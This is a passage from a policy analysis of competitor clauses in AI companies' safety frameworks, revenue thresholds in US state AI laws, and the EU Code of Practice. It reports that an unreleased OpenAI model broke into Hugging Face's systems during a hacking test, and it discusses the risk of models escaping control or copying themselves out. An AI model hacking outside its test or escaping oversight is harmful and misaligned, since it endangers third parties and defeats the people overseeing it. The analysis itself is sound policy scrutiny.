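These terms are looser than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to stay more protective than the rival, whereas Google DeepMind may accept security that only matches what others apply to similar models. Google DeepMind also does not promise to disclose when a comparison with rivals affected a decision, so it could rely on one without outsiders knowing. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, reports that the current version raised the recommended security for misuse risks by adding defences against insiders and well-resourced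 non-state attackers. The assessment criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, made the risk threshold itself depend on other companies' models. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this definition means that no model is critical once two companies have models that could enable the same scenario. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own conduct made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

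Meta has since largely dropped the test. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the old document in April 2026, a model is high-risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. More than one model can do that. "Uniquely enable" remains only as one of two ways for a model to reach the critical level. A rival's release might therefore move one of Meta's models from critical to high, but Meta would still have to reduce the risk before releasing it.

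Meta's new framework also allows for cost: Meta will protect the weights of critical models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". This exception doesn't apply to high-risk models, which are less dangerous. Google DeepMind counts "costs to innovation" against higher levels of security, but Meta's phrase comes closer to adjusting a requirement to a developer's means. It is unclear whether "practicable" refers to what Meta can afford or to what any company in its business could reasonably do.

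### What a company has to know about its rival

A company that wants to lower a safeguard because of a rival first has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold. This is hard even with its own models, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4. With a rival's model, the company may have to rely on published results, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

The company then has to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Developers keep some safeguards secret, and others can't be detected from a model's answers. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

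A company that overestimates its rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards has grounds to lower its own safeguards, and commercial pressure makes these mistakes more tempting. The opposite mistakes only lead it to keep the safeguards it has. Both judgments are easier when the rival has published its weights, since anyone can then test the model and try to remove its safeguards.

The company must also establish that lowering its safeguard would not meaningfully increase the total risk. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions:

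- **Awareness:** attackers know about the rival's unguarded model.
- **Low switching costs:** they can start using it without much trouble.
- **No complementarities:** two unguarded models together are no more useful to them than one.

They question the first two, although switching is probably easy in most cases. They think the last is unlikely to hold, because one model may be good at the parts of a task that the other does badly.

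In an invented example, 100 attackers seek help with a weapon, and 60 of them know of a rival's unguarded model and can use it. Those 60 can get help even if a company's own safeguards stop everyone who tries its model. If the company removes its safeguards, the other 40 can get help too, and the total rises by two thirds. More generally, if a share *a* of *N* attackers can use the rival's model, and the company's safeguards stop a share *g* of the rest, removing those safeguards lets *N*(1 − *a*)*g* more attackers get help.

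If the safeguards stop only half of the people who try, the number falls from 40 to 20. If 95 of the 100 can use the rival's model, even perfect safeguards stop only five. The argument for matching a rival is therefore strongest when the rival's model is well known and easy to use and the developer's own safeguards are weak. Even five more attackers might be too many, given the scale of harm these frameworks are meant to prevent. But OpenAI's clause would not let it remove its safeguards entirely, so the increase should be smaller than in the example. The calculation also assumes that the first 60 gain nothing from having a second model.

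### When the model itself is the danger

The argument is much weaker if the danger comes from a model that escapes human control. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, but here each additional model adds to the risk. Suppose each developer's model carries an independent 1% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. With two such models, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. With five, it is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The fifth model adds about 0.96 percentage points, almost as much as the first.

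The figures depend on the assumption that the risks are independent. If all five models shared a flaw and tended to fail together, the total would be lower. It would be higher if escaped models made each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code and strategies, as Williams and colleagues suggest they might.

Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists rivals' safeguards as a consideration for releasing a model that people could misuse, but not for releasing one that greatly accelerates AI research, though it lists rivals' security for both. OpenAI's clause covers all its tracked areas, but an honest assessment of overall risk should usually prevent OpenAI from using it for self-improvement.

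Williams and colleagues also point out that accidents such as harmful health advice increase with the number of people using a poorly guarded model. This matters for a company with many users, but most of these harms are less severe than those the frameworks address.

### How standards could slip

Even if every company judged its own effect correctly, standards could fall suddenly if one developer abandoned its safeguards and the others lowered theirs to stay competitive. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this decline. But if every company made the same promise and lowered its safeguards as far as the promise allowed, all of them would end up only slightly more protective than the most careless developer.

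The gradual route is harder to notice. Each company's small change raises the level of risk that the next company takes as its baseline. If ten such changes each raised the total risk by 5% (another invented figure), the total would be 63% higher. The Frontier Model Forum has itself warned of "risk creep". One remedy is a fixed baseline, like the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses for biological weapons, but OpenAI's clause on rivals doesn't include one.

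There is still a serious case for allowing some adjustment. A safeguard that no rival matches may cost a great deal and make the world hardly any safer, and the company could have spent the money and computing power on something more useful. This argument seems most plausible for theft by states. A state's hackers probably know which developers have comparable models, and they can attack the one with the worst security, so strong security at one developer offers limited protection. Google DeepMind recommends security aligned with RAND's SL4 for models that can fully automate AI research, but stresses that the whole field must adopt it.

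However, if strong security works only when everyone has it, that supports a common rule more than an exemption. Until such a rule exists, a company still benefits from keeping its safeguards. Williams and colleagues mention customers' trust, readiness for future regulation and protection of its reputation after an incident. A company that identifies a danger, guards against it and then drops the safeguard because a competitor did may also struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

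### What caution cost OpenAI in August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was developing. During a test of hacking ability, another of its unreleased models had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards.

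OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of publication. OpenAI also moved its research to more isolated systems, greatly expanded its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety concerns.

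The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August and confirms that Astra was Critical. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after first raising the alarm.

This is decent evidence of restraint. OpenAI had promised to announce any use of its clause on rivals, and it mentioned none in its accounts of the slowdown. Axios reports that Anthropic had also found that its models had breached real-world systems during tests, so OpenAI could have pointed to problems elsewhere, but it strengthened its safeguards instead. However, the argument from marginal risk would have been hard to make, because one of OpenAI's own models had attacked another company, and a competitor's carelessness would not have made that attack less harmful.

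OpenAI stopped only some of its work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. OpenAI had written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it when Astra reached that level.

The most concrete cost figure is OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Inference is the computing used to run a model, including when the model generates attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if that made up half of a company's computing bill, monitoring would add 10% to the bill. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially between workloads.

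A leading company can evidently bear these costs for a few weeks and still release its most capable model soon afterwards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* cites a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI would not pass the cost of monitoring directly to its customers, which suggests that it could absorb that cost too. The episode is weaker evidence that a company could bear a pause of many months, or one during which a rival took the lead. OpenAI also chose the measures and reported their cost itself, without giving a dollar figure.

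The 20% figure is of limited use for smaller developers. eWeek expects the extra computing to make it harder for new companies to enter the market. But monitoring is a running cost, so it takes about the same percentage from companies of any size, although one with little cash may find it harder to pay. Fixed costs are probably the larger disadvantage. A small developer would also have to build the detectors and isolate its research systems. It would need people ready to investigate the most serious alerts within 30 minutes and pause the activity if they could not rule out a real problem. OpenAI put no price on any of this, so we can't tell from its experience how large a developer would have to be to afford the same protection.

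## Revenue thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their safety frameworks and follow them, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer's obligations therefore depend on its own revenue, unlike the clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which depend on a rival's conduct.

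### Duties above and below $500 million

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the law aims to cover the largest developers and riskiest models without burdening smaller companies.

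The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out the duties in its September analysis of the bill:

| Provision | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
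| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of each new model's risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The basic facts include a model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, but nothing about dangerous abilities. A developer with $400 million in revenue could release a model without telling anyone whether it had tested the model for help with biological weapons. A smaller developer that hid a serious incident would break the law, but the civil penalty for failing to report applies only to large developers.

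Large developers still choose their own thresholds and safeguards. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

SB 53 is stricter than the company policies in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a search engine as an existing source, but not a rival's chatbot. This rules out part of the argument from marginal risk, though a developer can still put a competitor clause in its own framework.

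### How the threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million

SB 53 replaced a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required outside audits. One of Newsom's objections was that smaller models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it covered.

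After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size. Small firms can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown, and a size test may also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The experts preferred training compute to other measures of cost, but mainly as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look.

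In early July 2025, SB 53 had only a compute threshold. On 16 July the Assembly committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently used the same figure in a transparency proposal.

The committee presented the revenue threshold as a response to the experts' doubts about compute, which is a strange reading of a report that was more doubtful about developer size. Requiring developers to exceed a second threshold can only shrink the group the law covers, so it does nothing about dangerous models that the compute threshold misses. The committee's amendments also removed the bill's finding that 10²⁶ operations captured only developers "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their models. If that finding was right, the compute threshold already excluded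 poor startups, and the revenue threshold could help only companies that spent this much of their investors' money before they had many customers.

The July amendments also required annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the market. By 5 September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and set the revenue threshold at $500 million. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers.

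The committee's September analysis attributes all these changes to a wish "to address opposition concerns" but doesn't identify who asked for which. The letters it reprints show some of the requests. In July, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the attorney general's power over the definition, and the bill was amended as they wanted. They had also asked for a test based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They didn't get it, and in September they complained that the bill now ignored dangerous models from small developers. Anthropic supported the bill and praised its exemption for smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models".

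This record doesn't support a charge that large firms used the revenue threshold to keep competitors out. The higher threshold eased the requirements on companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million, and the trade groups wanted no size test at all. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, attributes the exemption to Wiener's coalition-building. The September version also tightened the bill in one respect, by giving all frontier developers the basic duties. In the July version, every duty fell on "large developers", so a company with revenue below $100 million would have had none.

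Dropping the audits fits Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture better. The California Report had called third-party risk assessment "essential", which provides an independent account of the public interest, and the bill moved away from it in the industry's favor. But the committee's analysis doesn't show which companies pressed for the change, and an elected legislature made it. There was also a respectable argument for the change, because commenters on a draft of the report had doubted that there were enough qualified auditors.

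### New York and Illinois

New York first measured a developer's size by its spending on AI computing rather than its revenue. The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A startup with no sales would have qualified if its investors had funded that much computing, while a supermarket chain's income from groceries would not have counted.

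In March 2026 New York replaced that test with California's $500 million revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Some of New York's terms are still stricter than California's. The amending bill for the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers of any size to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also register every two years and share the cost of the state office that administers the law. As in California, the penalties apply only to large developers.

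The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. It has the same two thresholds but restores the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that large developers will need an annual compliance audit by an independent third party from 2028, two years before California's audits would have begun. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act's whistleblower protections go further than California's, while New York's law has none.

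The Illinois law shows that a legislature can exempt smaller firms and still require outside audits of large ones. Because the cost of an audit is largely fixed, the exemption is probably worth more to a small developer in Illinois than in California or New York.

The three laws are otherwise similar enough to serve as a rough national standard, though Congress may yet override them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them in that role. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to let developers write their own frameworks, but it applies to developers of every size.

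### Two developers with the same model

Suppose a startup and a conglomerate have each trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and the two models are equally dangerous. The startup has annual revenue of $400 million, all from AI. The conglomerate has $40 billion, mostly from supermarkets and insurance, with only $100 million from AI. In all three states, the conglomerate has the full set of duties and the startup has only the basic ones, even though the startup's AI business is four times as large and its model probably has more users.

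The usual argument for exempting developers below a revenue threshold is that fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If the full duties cost $8 million a year, to use invented figures, they would take 2% of the revenue of a startup earning $400 million and 0.02% of that of a conglomerate earning $40 billion. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed SB 53, told the Assembly committee that detailed safety protocols would divert startups' resources from innovation. Out of Control accepts that the exemption has a practical justification, since it may stop the law from protecting established firms and may encourage newcomers to attempt very large training runs.

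But revenue is the wrong comparison for a company funded by investors. If each company spent $200 million to train its model, the same $8 million is 4% of the training cost for both. A firm that can raise the $200 million seems unlikely to stay out of the market because of the $8 million. The argument that compliance costs deter new entrants would be stronger if the law required expensive safeguards, such as defences against state-backed hackers. SB 53 is flexible about cost even without the exemption, because it requires no particular safeguard. A small developer could write a modest framework that suits its means and would then only have to follow it.

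Supporters of the exemption also argue that small firms rarely build dangerous models. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, defends the $500 million threshold because it places responsibility on developers with the most powerful and potentially riskiest systems. This may be roughly true at present, but if so, the exemption saves very few companies any money, because a firm that never trains a frontier model has no duties under these laws anyway. The threshold makes a difference only for a small company that has trained one, and in that case the assumption has failed. As Out of Control puts it, such a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". California's legislators more or less conceded the point when they wrote in their findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

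Another reason to worry more about the startup is that a company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of having to pay for a disaster deters a small company less. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $5 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. For a company that could pay the whole $5 billion, the measure avoids an expected loss of $25 million a year, so it is worth buying. A company with $600 million in assets can lose only that much, so the measure avoids an expected loss of just $3 million a year and isn't worth the price to the company.

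Few companies could pay for the worst accidents, so this argument supports safety rules for everyone. But it also suggests that exempting a firm from the rules is most harmful where liability has the least effect. The example assumes that a court would make the company pay. New York's law doesn't make that more likely, since it gives victims no right to sue over violations.

Exempting the startup from audits and quarterly summaries seems reasonable, because they cost a small firm as much as a large one. The case for exempting it from publishing test results and a safety framework is weak. Any responsible developer of such a model would have to do most of that work anyway, and without these documents nobody outside the company can tell whether the model is dangerous.

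### What the $500 million line does to growing firms

A company with $499 million in revenue has only the basic duties, while one with $501 million has the full set. Economists dislike such jumps because they can discourage growth, and Out of Control cites France, where extra obligations begin at fifty employees. US banking law has similar jumps, based on a bank's assets. If the startup makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue, it needs another $40 million in sales to earn back the $8 million that the full duties cost. A firm that expects to end up between $500 million and $540 million would do better to stop at $500 million.

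This probably matters less for AI developers than for French manufacturers. A successful developer may pass through that range in a few weeks, and its investors would object if it turned customers away to avoid writing a safety framework.

The delay is more worrying. The laws use revenue from the previous calendar year, so a developer whose revenue grew from $400 million in 2026 to $4 billion in 2027 would not take on the full duties until 2028. Until then, it could release several frontier models to ten times as many customers without publishing a risk assessment for any of them.

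Company-wide revenue is also a crude measure because any big firm that trains its own frontier model counts as a large developer, however little it earns from AI. Out of Control cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Few are likely to train a frontier model when they can license one, so the burden on them is mostly theoretical.

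The text is less clear about firms that adapt someone else's model. Out of Control reads SB 53 as excluding them. One commenter on the post disagreed, because the count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. On the commenter's reading, a bank that fine-tuned a frontier model with published weights might become a large frontier developer.

Revenue also doesn't measure how much money a developer has to spend. A startup could raise $2 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and still count as small because it had sold nothing. A developer that gives its model weights away may earn little from them, yet nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. This may be the most serious gap in the revenue test, because the small developer's decision about risk is harder to undo than the conglomerate's.

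The laws add up the revenues of all companies under common control, so a conglomerate can't avoid the threshold by moving its model into a subsidiary with no sales. But under New York's definition, a large investor that holds a minority stake without control is not an affiliate. A large technology company could therefore supply a startup with money and computing power, and the startup would still count as small.

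### Cheaper training and the yearly review

The compute threshold can also exempt dangerous models, whatever the developer's size. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve this figure every year. After two years it would take 10²⁶ operations, which is the threshold. From then on, a developer could train a model with that ability without having even the basic duties under these laws. The halving rate is hypothetical, but a different rate would change only the date.

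The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes quicker ways to fall below the computing-power threshold. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments dropped them. Newer reasoning models can also fall below the threshold because it counts only the computing power used in training, and they use much of theirs when answering questions.

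Distillation makes the compute threshold fairly easy to game. The definition in New York's bill counts the original training run and later changes to a model, but it doesn't mention the computing power used to train a separate teacher model. A developer could keep the teacher in-house and release only the student, which might be nearly as capable and fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The developer would still have duties for the teacher, but it wouldn't have to publish a report on the model that people actually use. Stephen Casper and co-authors have proposed accounting rules for AI costs and compute meant to close such loopholes without discouraging spending on safety.

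The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may soon cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation reports that Grok 3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025, and cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The think tank worries that developers of harmless models will have to prepare audits and reports. It wants Congress to have a federal centre write a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The projected growth would also change the effect of the revenue threshold. When only a few very large companies can afford such training, an exemption for smaller firms exempts almost nobody. If 200 models exceed the compute threshold, many may come from companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and the exemption would then leave a much larger share of frontier models without a public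 risk assessment.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department may propose criteria based on what models can do, but only the Legislature can adopt them. New York's office will include any recommended changes in an annual report starting in 2028.

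The trade groups reasonably argued that elected legislators should make such a decision, though leaving it to them makes the thresholds slower to change. The attorney general could not have used the earlier power to cover small firms anyway, because the July bill limited it to "well-resourced large developers".

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, treats which companies to cover as one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. The study also lists where some of its contributors have gone since they finished their work on it. Cuéllar, who had also helped lead the California Report, is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball of the advisory group is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves mean that the companies under review will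 have people who know the thresholds, and the reasons for them, very well. Such moves are common in a small field and don't show that anyone slanted the advice to suit a future employer.

The July version of SB 53 would also have required the attorney general to tell the Legislature promptly if less well-resourced developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk. Later amendments removed that duty along with the attorney general's power. The department's annual report is now the obvious place for such a warning.

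## Relief for smaller providers in the EU Code of Practice

Under the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the duty to make a powerful model safe depends on the model and applies to a startup as much as to Google. The EU has no equivalent of the $500 million revenue threshold in the American state laws, but it gives smaller firms easier ways to show that they comply.

The extra duties fall on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". A provider is roughly a company that puts a model on the market. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the category currently covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 of the Act makes no exception for small providers. It requires every provider of such a model to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep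 the model secure.

Because Article 55 is vague about how to do all this, the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a voluntary Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Companies can comply in other ways, but signing the Code brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

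### What small firms may do differently

According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 109*, EU lawmakers thought that a provider's obligations under the Act should depend partly on its size, and that small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) should have "simplified ways" to comply that don't cost too much. A recital guides interpretation but creates no duties, and the binding text is narrower. Article 56(5) requires performance indicators and reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity, while Article 56(2) ties the assessment and management of systemic risks to the risks themselves. The Act therefore uses both senses of proportionality, to risk and to a firm's means, but only reporting is supposed to vary with means.

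The Code mostly keeps to this division. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) offers relief to SMEs, which have fewer than 250 employees, and to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". Before releasing a model, every provider must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, but smaller firms may include less detail "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". They may also make one board member responsible for overseeing risk, where a larger company would normally use a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations.

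The commitments to keep risks acceptable, install safeguards against misuse and protect model weights make no allowance for the provider's size. Unless a model is exempt from the security duties, its provider must plan to stop attackers that include a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A provider may replace a listed security measure with one that suits its organisation better, but the substitute must achieve the same objective. Samwald and colleagues also expect companies to give the people who manage risk enough staff, money and computing power for the risks involved.

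A less detailed report could still make a model less safe, because the AI Office would be less likely to notice weak safeguards. The report contains the provider's test results and its argument that the risks are acceptable, and the Code sets no minimum level of detail for small firms.

### How the relief changed between drafts

In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) set out separate principles for proportionality to risk and to the provider's size. They planned performance indicators that would reflect a provider's size and capacity "where appropriate", even for models with systemic risk. They also assumed there would be few such models. If that proved wrong, they might add more tiers to focus on the models with the largest or most severe risks.

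The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, would have let some SMEs test their models less rigorously if they lacked the expertise or money to do more. According to ACT, a trade association for app developers, the draft held evaluations to the standards of leading scientific journals or machine learning conferences. These SMEs could depart from those standards if they notified the AI Office and agreed on an alternative.

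ACT complained that small firms were "effectively held to the same standards as major developers" despite the flexibility they were offered. The draft gave no examples of an acceptable alternative, and many small firms had no lawyers to negotiate one. ACT asked for templates, checklists and requirements tailored to a company's size.

The final Code dropped the exception and requires every provider's evaluations to be scientifically rigorous and reproducible. It also dropped the performance indicators, although the Future of Life Institute had told small businesses to expect separate ones. In place of the exception, the AI Office "may provide support or resources" to help smaller firms work with outside evaluators.

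This seems a better way to help, because a small provider that borrows evaluators or computing power from the AI Office can meet the full standard at a lower cost, whereas the exception would have saved money by leaving dangers undiscovered. ACT's complaint still has some force, because "may" gives a small firm no right to help. But this matters less in practice than ACT implies, since few app developers train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. Bloomberg also reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, so ACT does not speak purely for small firms.

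### Who had access to the drafters

Model providers had access to the drafting process that other groups lacked. The second draft mentions special workshops for providers, led by the chairs and vice-chairs, in addition to the working group meetings and a public consultation that drew 427 submissions. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that these workshops gave large technology companies privileged access, while civil society groups had much more limited opportunities to take part. Signatories can now also discuss how to apply the Code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office.

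To show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would have to find a change that harmed the public and trace it to the companies. Access alone isn't enough. One candidate is the provision that requires companies to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions. CSET objects that this reduces public scrutiny, but doesn't attribute it to lobbying. Removing the exception for small firms probably suits large providers, who would otherwise have faced competitors whose models were tested less thoroughly. But it also suits anyone who wants dangerous models properly tested, so it is poor evidence of capture.

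### The "similarly safe" provision

A provider of any size may skip some of the Code's duties if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed a full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well, which is assumed for its own models, but for others only if it has all the information it would need to assess them fully, including the weights. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

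The provider then compares the two models separately for each kind of risk. The new model passes only if the provider foresees no materially different way it could cause harm and knows of no difference, including in safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, although the provider may ignore small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider has to leave a safety margin for uncertainty and justify its conclusion in the Model Report.

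If the model passes, the provider may skip:

- independent external evaluation;
- free access for outside evaluators after release;
- six-monthly updates of the Model Report, if the model passes for every risk the provider has identified;
- publication of a summary of the report.

The provider must still assess the model itself, keep its risks acceptable and maintain its safeguards. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

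This is much stricter than OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses on rivals. A provider can't rely on a rival's model if it has reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, and it usually can't see enough of a closed model to rely on it. A provider that does rely on a rival's model gets less outside checking, but no permission to weaken its filters or security.

The provision has weaknesses, though. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it under the Code. Small gains can also add up, because a similarly safe model that has completed its own risk assessment can apparently become the reference for the next one. If each of ten successive models scores one point higher than the one before, the last scores ten points higher than the model that outside evaluators tested.

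The provision also tends to favour established providers. Suppose an external evaluation costs €300,000, and a large company releases ten models in a year, eight of them similarly safe to the other two. It pays for two evaluations, or €60,000 per model. A newcomer with no earlier model to compare pays €300,000 for its only release, unless it finds a suitable open model. (A provider that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty.)

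The Code comes closer to a competitor clause in its rules on security. A model is exempt from all of them if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, even if that open model is unsafe. This makes sense for misuse, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the security duties also include isolating a model so that it can't copy itself out, and the existence of an open model doesn't make such an escape less dangerous. The provider would have to address that danger under its general duty to keep risks acceptable.

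This exemption may be worth more to a small provider some way behind the frontier than all the relief the Code offers specifically to small firms, because much of the cost of security is fixed.

### Mistral and the 2023 fight over foundation models

Before the Act passed, France, Germany and Italy tried to win much lighter rules, partly to protect European newcomers. Their joint paper, which Reuters reported on in November 2023, opposed binding rules for foundation models, then the usual term for general-purpose models. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", at first without sanctions. Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, had argued for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

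The three governments lost on the main point when negotiators agreed in December 2023 on binding duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Probably only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded that threshold at the time, so Mistral initially avoided the extra duties without an exemption for small firms. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. Some members of the European Parliament then complained that the campaign for European independence had served American companies.

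Mistral's lobbying fairly easily meets Carpenter and Moss's requirement of intent and action. The European Parliament's June 2023 position, which included binding duties for all foundation models, is one account of the public interest. It is harder to show that Mistral moved the law away from that position. The final Act requires less of ordinary models than Parliament wanted, but negotiators were already discussing a tiered system in October, before the joint paper. The governments also had their own reasons to want a European AI industry. The episode looks more like a mostly failed attempt at corrosive capture than a proven case, and even calling it an attempt assumes that lighter rules would have harmed the public.

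The proposal was also broader than the argument from competitive need required. If newcomers couldn't afford to comply, lawmakers could have given relief only to them, but the joint paper proposed lighter rules for every developer, including OpenAI and Google. Removing a fixed cost for everyone helps small firms most in proportion to their size, but the proposal would also have freed the largest companies from binding safety duties on more capable models.

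### Enforcement and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

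The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, the AI Office has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, so thin reports from small providers are more of a concern.

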